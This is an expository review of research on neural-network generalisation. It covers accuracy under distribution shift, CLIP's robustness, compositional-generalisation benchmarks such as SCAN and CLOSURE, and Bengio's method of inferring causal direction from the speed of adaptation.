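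The theory from 2009 doesn't predict a line. Bounds like the one Ben-David and colleagues proved allow a model's accuracy on a second distribution to lie anywhere within a wide band. Recht and colleagues offered a simple account of how a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution lying below a value. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the whole set is

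accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Stretching the axes undoes the Φ and leaves a straight-line function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so the models' pairs of stretched accuracies must all lie on one line. In this account, the only thing that changes with the data is that the new images are harder, on a single scale that applies to all models. Recht and colleagues presented the account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The scale would also have to measure difficulty for machines only, given how well people did.

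### Effective robustness

The line creates a problem for anyone who claims to have made a network more robust. A new training method might raise accuracy on the new images merely by raising accuracy on all images. Taori and colleagues separated the two effects with a measure they called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a standard model with the same acc₁.

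Suppose model A scores 75% on the old ImageNet test and 69% on the new one, while model B scores 85% and 74%. Taori and colleagues fit β on a stretched scale, but the straight line above is close enough for this example. It predicts that A will score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, on the new test, so A's effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. It predicts about 74% for B, so B's effective robustness is zero. B is more accurate on both tests, but A loses only 6 points between them, about half the 12-point loss the line predicts for it.

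Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Most of those techniques had been developed on artificial changes such as added noise or blur, and they gave little or no effective robustness on natural changes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural changes, and even this was unreliable. On changes of dataset, the best of the highly accurate models gained about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero. In 2020 Taori and colleagues thought solving the problem would probably take new algorithms.

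### Where the line breaks or reverses

Accuracy under familiar conditions doesn't always predict accuracy under new ones. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. An engineer with data only from the familiar hospitals could not tell which models would work at the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship between the two accuracies, although noise with the same statistical structure as the images mostly restored it.

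The relation can even reverse, so that the models with the best ordinary scores do worst under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label well in training but less well in the shifted test. When few training labels were wrong, models that scored higher on the ordinary test also scored higher on the shifted one, but when many were wrong, they scored lower on it. On satellite images, stopping training before the network had memorised the wrong labels kept the relation positive.

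Even when accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy across a standard benchmark, the relationship can reverse on a large subset of the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several standard datasets. They then wrote an algorithm to search the out-of-distribution test images for a large subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. For chest X-rays, they trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 test X-rays but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Accuracy on the remaining quarter therefore rose steeply enough with ordinary accuracy to make the overall correlation positive. Models that were better overall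 did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

An algorithm picked the subset in order to get this result, so there was reason to be suspicious of it. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models that had played no part in the search, including networks of a different design, and it held up. Subsets picked at random kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the search wasn't just finding hard or mislabelled cases. The subsets varied in size, and in a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only about 6% of the test images formed one. It is often unclear what the images in a subset have in common, and for tissue slides nobody knows. For wildlife cameras, the selected bobcats tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the ones left out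 were centred and in daylight, like the training pictures.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that a test meant to catch models that rely on misleading cues, like the grass behind the cow, has to make those cues stop working. Models that rely on them most should then score worse. A strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the test suggests that the cues still work, so the test can't catch the models that rely on them. Most popular benchmarks show such a correlation.

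If they are right, the results of Miller and colleagues are weaker evidence against Bengio's claim than they seem, because the benchmarks left out the changes he was worried about. But this argument risks being circular, since anyone who accepts only tests on which ordinary training does badly will always find that it does badly. The kind of change a deployed system will meet depends on where it is used, for example on the hospitals and cameras that supply its data, and can't be determined from a benchmark.

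### CLIP leaves the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It has one network for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that they produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for an image and another image's caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

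CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet test, where most networks trained on ImageNet lost 12, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). It also lost much less on sketches, paintings and other artwork, and ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds. Years of work on new algorithms had achieved nothing comparable on the re-collected test or ObjectNet. This is the best evidence in image recognition against the view that scaling up wouldn't be enough.

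CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which of them made it more robust. To test the effect of training on captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

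They then tried to get CLIP's robustness without its use of language. The data was a collection of nearly 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training was known to produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then gave it class labels for about 1.7 million of them by searching the captions for class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

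The other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Rewording the phrases that CLIP compares with each picture changed its accuracy but added no real robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet images with methods like CLIP's stayed on the ordinary line. The number of images didn't explain the robustness either, since earlier experiments had shown that more images from the same distribution only move a model along the line. OpenAI's own tests had already ruled out the size and design of the network. That left the training distribution, and Fang and colleagues concluded that its diversity was the main cause.

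This gives a more precise answer to Bengio's question about growing datasets and models. Bigger networks and more of the same data improved accuracy but did not lift models above the line relating accuracy under the original conditions to accuracy under changed ones. Training on more kinds of data did lift them above it.

But the 6-point figure should be read with care, because part of CLIP's advantage may come from never having specialised in one dataset, which is useful in practice but isn't the same as coping with unfamiliar data. An ordinary ImageNet network is familiar with the kind of images in the old test but not the new one, while CLIP hadn't trained on ImageNet's labelled examples and so wasn't specialised for either. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them, with no further training, on the old and new versions of CIFAR-10. The gap between the two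 versions was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, probably because the ImageNet networks had never had the chance to learn the quirks of the old version. Fang and colleagues also cite findings by other researchers that further training of a robust model on one dataset steadily reduces its effective robustness.

### Taking the sketches out of the web

Fang and colleagues' result leaves open how much of CLIP's success on sketches came from having trained on sketches.

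Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with evidence that overlap between training and test images helps. They measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP recognised 35% of the test sketches with no close counterpart in the collection, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

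Researchers tested whether CLIP did well because its training data contained close copies of the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every image in CLIP's web training data that was more similar than that. By this measure, the test images were then no more similar to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. They retrained CLIP from scratch, and to their surprise it did only slightly worse, so close copies couldn't explain its success.

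In an earlier experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP seemed to cope with unfamiliar images. In 2024, the same group trained CLIP only on natural photographs, and it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. The two results are consistent because the filter used in the earlier experiment had left many such images in the training data. The group found that at least 6.4% of that filtered collection, some 12 million images, still consisted of drawings, paintings and the like. CLIP had needed sketches in its training data, though not ones that closely matched the test images.

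To sort the images, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier on most of them, set strictly enough that about 98% of the images it classified as natural were correct. Roughly a million of the 57 million "natural" photographs could still have been something else, so a perfectly clean test might show a larger loss. Some of what the models learned from photographs alone did carry over to renditions.

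Together, these experiments support a fairly specific version of Bengio's claim. Networks trained on varied data can handle more than near-copies of their training examples, including objects they may not have seen before in a familiar style. They do much less well on a style that is missing from the training data. Developers can often fix this by collecting examples of the missing style, if they know beforehand what it is and can find enough of them. A hospital, for example, can't supply training images now from a scanner it will buy next year.

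### Losses in current models

The ImageNet and WILDS networks date from 2020 or earlier and were trained on a tiny fraction of the data used today, so the figures above don't measure how much accuracy the models people use in 2026 lose.

Recent work on multimodal models, which take both images and text, still describes the problem as open. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents, screenshots, or pictures with unusual lighting or viewpoints. It also describes a subtler failure, in which swapping the colours of two objects or editing a number in a chart changes the correct answer but often doesn't change the model's answer. *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on models that interpret satellite and aerial images, reviews studies in which degraded images substantially harmed the models' reasoning,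 and in which rewording a question without changing its meaning could change the answer. These papers give good reason to think that losses persist, but they don't measure the loss for the strongest current models.

A 2025 study shows why the loss of accuracy is hard to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues took subsets of images on which ordinary networks had done worse the more accurate they were on familiar images, and tested vision-language models on them without further training. The vision-language models that were more accurate on the familiar images were also more accurate on these subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on one set of everyday objects to 0.94 on chest X-rays and 1.00 on tissue slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models may have trained on neither group of images, in which case there was no familiar set to compare with, or on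 both, since many of these datasets are public.

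## Recombining familiar parts in new ways

A network can also fail when a test combines familiar parts in new ways. Three days after his keynote, Bengio wrote on a slide in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (2019) that systematic generalisation was "not very successful with current DL". The slide cited experiments with SCAN, a small artificial language of commands, and two studies in which networks answered questions about pictures. All three used artificial data, so the experimenters knew exactly which combinations the training data left out.

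The question predates deep learning's success. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", as Goodale and Mascarenhas recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). A system that handles symbols has this ability almost automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same pieces by the same rule. The design of an ordinary neural network does not guarantee this ability.

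### Jumping twice

SCAN has 20,910 commands, made from 13 words, and each translates into a sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

LTURN is a turn to the left, "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, a design that reads a sentence one word at a time and that dominated machine translation in those years. They then divided the commands between training and testing in several ways:

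| What the test commands have in common | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a random 20% of all commands) | 99.8% |
| They combine "turn left" with other words, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| They require 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| They combine "jump" with other words, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But the pieces of each test command had usually appeared many times in training, so the network only had to rearrange them.

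In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" by itself and every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". A person who learned "jump" this way could immediately follow the command "jump twice", but the networks almost never could. A network represents each word internally as a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15. This suggests the network had not learned that "jump" was the same sort of word. The networks did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", which gave them plenty of practice at using it.

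Even that success was odd. In a typical run, the network made 45 mistakes with "turn left", all when "turn left" or "turn left thrice" was joined to another command. It could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test may not have a right answer, because nothing in the training commands strictly implies that "jump" combines like "walk". A learner could consistently conclude that "jump" only occurs alone, and people assume otherwise because of an inductive bias. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. It could learn the pattern, but it needed dozens of examples, while a learner applying a rule would have needed none. The failure on longer commands is clearer, since the training data illustrated every word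 in them. The networks failed partly because they stopped too soon, but even when Lake and Baroni forced the best one to produce the right number of actions, it reached only 60.2%.

### What raised the scores on SCAN

Other researchers soon did much better, mostly by supplying some of the structure themselves. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a network operate a small symbolic machine that stores partial results, and the combined system scored 100%. Switching to another general-purpose design helped only partly. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, recombined words better than recurrent ones, but their mistakes were unsystematic, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

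Data augmentation adds artificial training examples without changing the network. Andreas (2020), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, made new commands by swapping fragments that occur in similar surroundings, which put "jump" into places where only "walk" had appeared. This procedure assumes that such fragments are interchangeable, an assumption the network lacked. Accuracy on the "jump" test rose to 87%.

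Pretraining on ordinary text solved one SCAN test but barely helped with the other. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2021) took T5, a language model pretrained on web text, and trained it further on SCAN. It scored about 99% on the "jump" test but under 15% on the test with longer outputs. Web text often combines "jump" with words like "twice" and "left", so the verb was hardly new to T5.

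Prompting eventually overcame the length problem too. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that broke a command into shorter ones, translated those, and built the full answer from the results. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, including the one with longer outputs. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts it scored 16%. SCAN's data was public, so the model may have seen it in training, but if it had remembered the answers, it shouldn't have needed help splitting the commands. This looks like real recombination, though the researchers had shown the model how to split the commands.

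High scores on SCAN don't necessarily carry over to similar tasks. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. They found that models that did well in one direction didn't always do well in the other.

Two later tests, CFQ and COGS, use richer language. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020) introduced CFQ, which pairs questions with database queries. They split the data so that individual words and rules were about equally common in training and testing, but their combinations differed as much as possible. Three network designs scored above 95% on a random split and below 20% on this one. In COGS, a model must produce a logical formula that expresses a sentence's meaning. Most of its tests use a noun or verb in a different role from the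 one it had in training, while a few require new and more complex sentence structures.

### Questions about pictures

Networks tested on SCAN had to learn how to combine words from the words alone. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether building the right structure into a network would help. They gave networks pictures of five scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether there was an A to the left of a B. In the hardest version, each symbol that came first in a question was paired with only one other symbol in training, and with the remaining 34 in the test. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

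Two general-purpose designs, FiLM and MAC, were wrong on 35% and 14% of the new pairings. MAC's figure is an average over 15 training runs that varied widely, 3 of which were nearly perfect. The same design trained on the same kind of data could therefore do well or badly by chance.

A neural module network did much better. It assembles small networks to suit the question, in this case one for each object and a third for the relation between them. When the modules were arranged in a tree, with both object modules feeding into the relation module, the network was almost perfect. When the same modules were arranged in a chain, each passing its output to the next, the network did barely better than chance on new pairings, although it learned the task easily if training included every pair. Modules helped only when their connections matched the structure of the question.

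Bahdanau and colleagues had supplied that structure by hand. When they had the networks learn whether to use the tree or the chain during training, the result depended heavily on the initial probability of each. In the hardest version of the task, networks that began with a 10% probability of using the tree mostly kept using the chain, and got 32% or 48% of the questions wrong, depending on the type of module. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) therefore warns against comparing modular and ordinary networks directly, because the modular ones are given the best layout. The result supports both Bengio's view that structure matters and Marcus's suspicion that people have to build it in.

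Bengio then helped to run a harder test. CLEVR is a collection of questions about computer-drawn scenes, on which the best networks scored 97% to 99% or more. Some of its questions identify an object by a property it shares with another, such as the cube that is the same size as the brown one, and others compare two objects, but none does both. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) wrote seven sets of questions that combine these familiar parts in ways that had zero probability in CLEVR. One question asks whether a rubber object the same size as the grey cylinder has the same colour as the shiny block.

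MAC scored 99% on one set and between 64% and 77% on the other six. An older module network fell to 45% on one set even when the researchers specified which modules to use and how to connect them, although the same type of module had been almost perfect on the letters and digits. The network's modules passed large grids of numbers to one another, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this let them become too dependent on the modules they were usually connected to. They designed new modules that pass on only a short list of numbers, and with the correct layout these scored between 86% and 99%. This is a small piece of evidence for Bengio's idea that modules should exchange little information.

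They also tested how quickly the networks could adapt. After 36 examples of each new kind of question, networks that first translate the question into a program reached their normal accuracy on six of the seven sets. MAC improved from 65% to 81% on one of the comparison sets, still clearly below its normal accuracy.

### Practising on made-up languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether a network that can't work out from one language how new words combine could learn to do so by training on many languages. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

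Training consisted of 100,000 episodes, each with its own made-up language. A language had four words for colours and three that rearrange or repeat colours. In each episode the network received up to 14 study examples, such as:

- dax → red
- dax fep → red red red
- wif blicket dax → green red green
- dax kiki lug → blue red

The input also contained a query, for example "wif blicket dax kiki lug". In this episode "fep" triples the colour before it, "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" reverses the order of what is on either side of it, so the right answer is blue, green, red, green. Training adjusted the weights to make such answers more likely. In the next episode "fep" might be a colour and "dax" might reverse things, so memorising the words' meanings was useless, and the network had to get better at working them out from the examples in the input.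 After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a language whose set of rules had not appeared in any training episode.

They gave the same test to 25 people, who had no special practice beforehand:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave every word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
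| Errors with the reversing word that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in accuracy is less striking than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network with the correct answer to about 80% of the queries and a human-like mistake for the rest, a ratio they chose to reflect how often people had been right. The network's figures in the table come from sampling its answers in proportion to their probability. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right, which is better evidence of its ability. The network also predicted fairly well which questions people would find hard, and this is better evidence that it resembles them than the match in accuracy.

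The method also worked on the older tests. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk" from episode to episode. Errors on the "jump" test fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer after ordinary training. On the parts of COGS that involve new uses of words, errors fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that meta-learning allowed a network to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples.

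However, the network got every case wrong on SCAN's longer outputs and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query itself is unlike the study examples. It still can't handle episodes that are themselves unlike the training episodes, as the no-free-lunch argument for meta-learning would lead you to expect. The training extends the distribution from sentences to languages, but the network is still limited to that wider distribution.

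### How far the skill reached

Critics found that the network's ability to generalise had fairly narrow limits. Goodale and Mascarenhas asked Lake and Baroni's most rule-following network 100 random new queries in the same language that people had learned. They repeated each query with every possible pairing of words and colours, since the pairing shouldn't matter to a system that has grasped the rules. The network was always right on 51 queries, always wrong on 25, and inconsistent on the rest. On one query, it was right 62% of the time when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation, and 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

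They also changed the word that triples a colour so that it repeated the colour a different number of times. In training, such words had always produced between two and eight colours, and the network couldn't learn a word that produced one or nine. The failure at nine isn't very informative because the set-up doesn't allow answers longer than eight colours, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). But Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without any words that produced four colours. A learner with a general notion of repetition would have managed four after training on three and five, but the network couldn't do so reliably.

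Woydt and colleagues suggested that the network might have been partly memorising. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking progress, 179 used a set of rules that had already occurred in training, if you ignore which word carries which meaning. This overlap doesn't explain the results in the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept the rules of the language used there out of training under every relabelling. But it does make good scores on the other languages less impressive. On the worst of these, the network answered only 41% of queries correctly, partly because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

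The broader objection is that the network practised exactly the skill that the test measured. Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that this practice is the point of the method. They think networks had failed because training rewarded something else, and researchers only hoped that the ability would appear as a by-product. Lake and Baroni add that people practise too. Children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine words, they get better at learning new words as they grow, and mastering algebra or programming takes years of schooling.

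This is a reasonable answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't make the two kinds of practice equal. Lake and Baroni admit that no child works through thousands of little grammars. The 25 people had presumably practised on ordinary language and schoolwork, then carried the skill over to coloured circles within minutes, whereas the network both practised and was tested on coloured circles. It is still unknown how people would do on the critics' harder queries, because Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test any people, though they strongly suspect that people would be more consistent.

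Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know *why* minds are systematic, which even a network that never made a mistake wouldn't explain. That objection matters less here because Bengio's claim was about how well networks perform, so a network that reliably gets new combinations right would be enough to answer him.

### When the parts interfere with one another

Success on all these tests might still overstate a network's ability, because the tests are simple in ways that real problems aren't. A SCAN command names the actions and their order, so the network only has to translate it. The actions also barely affect one another, since walking is the same whether or not you have just jumped. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) built a puzzle without these simplifications. The network sees a six-by-six board of digits and the board it should become, and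 has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Each move shifts or swaps rows or columns, or rotates a small block, and later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million puzzles. The largest solved 79.6% of new puzzles made the same way as the training puzzles. It solved 55.3% of puzzles built from moves that cancel or overlap in particular patterns, and 15.8% of the longest of these. Accuracy also dropped on puzzles no longer than those in training, so length doesn't fully explain the drop.

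They then put the simplifications back. When the moves affected separate parts of the board, the largest network solved 78.4%, about as many as on the ordinary test. When it received every move except the last, it solved 65.3%, or 78.4% if it could make eight attempts. The second comparison is weaker because finding one move is much easier than finding nine. But the first is good evidence that a network can look systematic on a test like SCAN and still struggle once the parts interact.

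The experiment also bears on Bengio's question about scale, because the networks ranged from about 1 million to 88 million weights and all had the same training data. Larger networks were clearly better at new combinations, with the share of difficult puzzles solved rising steadily from 16.1% to 55.3%. As size increased, the gap between scores on ordinary and difficult puzzles first widened from 10 percentage points to 39, then narrowed to 24. The largest network was still tiny next to a modern language model, so the experiment doesn't show where the trend ends.

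### Recombination or exposure

The web text used to pretrain language models may already contain a test's combinations, as T5's presumably contained "jump twice". Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, and argue that it makes the usual division into training and test sets unreliable.

Nonsense languages avoid much of the problem, and the early evidence from tests that used them was mixed. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That was worse than the 25 volunteers, even though GPT-4 had presumably been trained on far more examples of words in combination than any person has read.

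Xu and colleagues instead gave models all 16 cases of a simple rule, without holding any back, and asked for a computer program that reproduces them. Each case turns four letters into a four-by-four grid, and each letter controls four squares. A model that uses this structure can write a short program with one rule per letter, but a program that lists all 16 cases also gets every case right. They scored the programs from 0, for a list or a program with enough errors to be no better, to 100, for the shortest rules with no mistakes.

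When each letter controlled a row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 92.9. The scores fell to 27.3 and 30.4 when each letter controlled a column, and to 0.7 and 10.0 when it controlled four random squares. The rule is equally simple in all three versions, but text runs along rows, so the pattern is easiest to see in the row version. In the random version, o3-mini's programs were still almost always correct, because they were little more than lists of the cases. Models that didn't reason before answering mostly did worse, and GPT-4o scored 0 throughout.

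A model that detected the rule but wrote a list anyway would get the same score as one that missed the rule. The scores also describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken, so they shouldn't be taken as a limit on what language models can do in late 2026. They do show that a correct answer can come from a list as easily as from a rule, even when there is a rule to find.

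The strongest evidence that networks can recombine familiar parts comes from the controlled experiments, which rule out exposure as the explanation. The tree-shaped network handled more than 1,200 pairings it had never trained on, and Lake and Baroni's transformer learned a language that combined familiar kinds of rule in a way absent from its training. Both results depended on people who knew what kind of combination would be tested and designed the network or its training to suit. For networks with ordinary training, Bengio's "not very successful" was a fair description in 2019. For a large pretrained model, a good score on familiar English words is weak evidence either way, since it probably reflects some recombination and a good deal of exposure, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

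## Inferring cause and effect from the speed of adaptation

Bengio wanted networks to discover structure for themselves by learning from changes in distribution. His January 2019 paper tried this on about the simplest structure possible, one causal link between two variables. Suppose a program has data on rain and umbrellas from before and after a change in the climate, and has to work out whether rain causes open umbrellas or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues proposed choosing the causal direction that lets a model adapt faster to the new data. This worked in their experiments, but two years later Bengio co-wrote an analysis showing that the model that adapts faster sometimes has the wrong causal direction.

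### The small-change hypothesis

Bengio (2019), in *Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, a talk at Stanford that March, gave the name "small change" to his assumption that a shift in distribution involves only a few mechanisms. In symbols, a causal model of m variables writes their joint probability as a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(V₁, …, Vₘ) = P(V₁ | causes of V₁) × … × P(Vₘ | causes of Vₘ).

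The small-change hypothesis says that a shift alters one or a few of these factors and leaves the rest exactly as they were.

According to Bengio, a learner with the right causal structure should recover quickly from such a shift. He contrasted this with a standard neural network, in which every weight contributes to every relationship between the variables, so any change means adjusting all the weights.

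The hypothesis applies only when the probability is split into causal factors. If a model splits it differently, the same small change in the world can alter every factor. The method tries to detect this difference.

### Two models that fit equally well

In a hypothetical town, it rains on 30% of days, and one resident has an umbrella open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A "rain-first" model stores these three numbers. An "umbrella-first" model stores the chance that the umbrella is open (0.34), the chance of rain when it is open (0.79) and the chance of rain when it is closed (0.05).

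The two models make identical predictions. The chance of a rainy day with an open umbrella is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 in one and 0.34 × 0.79 = 0.27 in the other, and they also agree on the other three combinations. This holds for any data. Suppose that A takes a certain value in n_A of n examples, B takes a certain value in n_B of them, and both happen together in n_AB. Then the two models estimate the probability of the pair as

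(n_A / n) × (n_AB / n_A) = n_AB / n = (n_B / n) × (n_AB / n_B).

More data from the same town therefore can't show which model is causal. Now suppose the climate changes and it rains on 70% of days, while the resident's habits stay the same:

| Model | Number it stores | Old climate | New climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-first | Chance of rain | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Rain-first | Chance of an open umbrella on a rainy day | 0.90 | 0.90 |
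| Rain-first | Chance of an open umbrella on a dry day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella-first | Chance of an open umbrella | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Umbrella-first | Chance of rain if the umbrella is open | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Umbrella-first | Chance of rain if the umbrella is closed | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The rain-first model has to change one number, while the umbrella-first model has to change all three. If the cause and the effect can each take N values, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 numbers when the cause changes. The reversed model has to relearn N − 1 numbers for the effect and another N − 1 for each of the effect's N values, for a total of N² − 1. With N = 10, the causal model relearns 9 numbers and the reversed model relearns 99.

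Bengio and colleagues backed this count with a short proof. Each training example shifts a model's parameters. If a mechanism was learned correctly and hasn't changed, the shifts in its parameters cancel out on average, so only the parameters of mechanisms that did change move consistently. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to learn. Bengio and colleagues therefore expected the causal model to adapt faster.

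### Turning speed into a training signal

The method uses the two loops of meta-learning. It first trains both models on plenty of data from the original distribution. Each episode then provides a few examples from a new distribution. In the inner loop, both models train on these examples, and the method records the probability each model assigns to them along the way. The product of these probabilities is L₁ for the rain-first model and L₂ for the umbrella-first model. Both models start with the same predictions, so any difference between L₁ and L₂ comes from how they adapt.

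The outer loop adjusts a single number, g, which represents the program's belief about the direction of the arrow. The sigmoid function s(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns g into a probability that the rain-first model is right. The outer loop tries to reduce the regret,

R = −log[ s(g) L₁ + (1 − s(g)) L₂ ],

which is low when the belief favours the model that gave the new examples a higher probability. The gradient of R, which is its slope as g changes, is

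dR/dg = s(g) − s(g + D), with D = log L₁ − log L₂.

Here s(g) is the belief before the episode, and s(g + D) is the belief that Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would give after it.

Suppose g starts at 0, so the two directions are equally likely, and the rain-first model gives the first episode's data three times the probability that the umbrella-first model does. Then D = log 3, or about 1.1, and s(g + D) is 0.75. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. With a step size of 1, gradient descent subtracts the gradient from g, which raises g to 0.25 and the belief in the rain-first model from 0.5 to 0.56. The program then resets both models to their original training and starts the next episode.

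Bengio and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, the belief eventually settles on whichever model has the higher log-likelihood on average over many episodes. This guarantees that the method finds the model that adapts better, but that model is the causal one only if causal models do adapt better.

### The 2019 experiments

To test this, Bengio and colleagues generated artificial data in which A causes B and each variable can take 10 values. They drew 100 random training distributions and changed the probabilities of A in 100 random ways for each, for a total of 10,000 runs. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because either model can learn the new distribution with enough data.

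They then ran the full method with 20 new examples per episode. The belief in the correct direction rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 episodes, whether each variable had 10 possible values or 100. The method also worked with continuous variables, and with small neural networks in place of the probability tables.

They also tried a case in which the program didn't receive A and B directly. They treated each pair of values as a point on a plane and rotated it by 45 degrees, so each number the program received was a mixture of A and B. The program's encoder could rotate the points again, by an angle it had to learn. The program adjusted this angle and g together to reduce the regret, and over 1,000 rounds of training the angle settled at a value that separated A from B again. An encoder for photographs would have to learn far more than one angle, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that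 they had tried only the simplest possible case.

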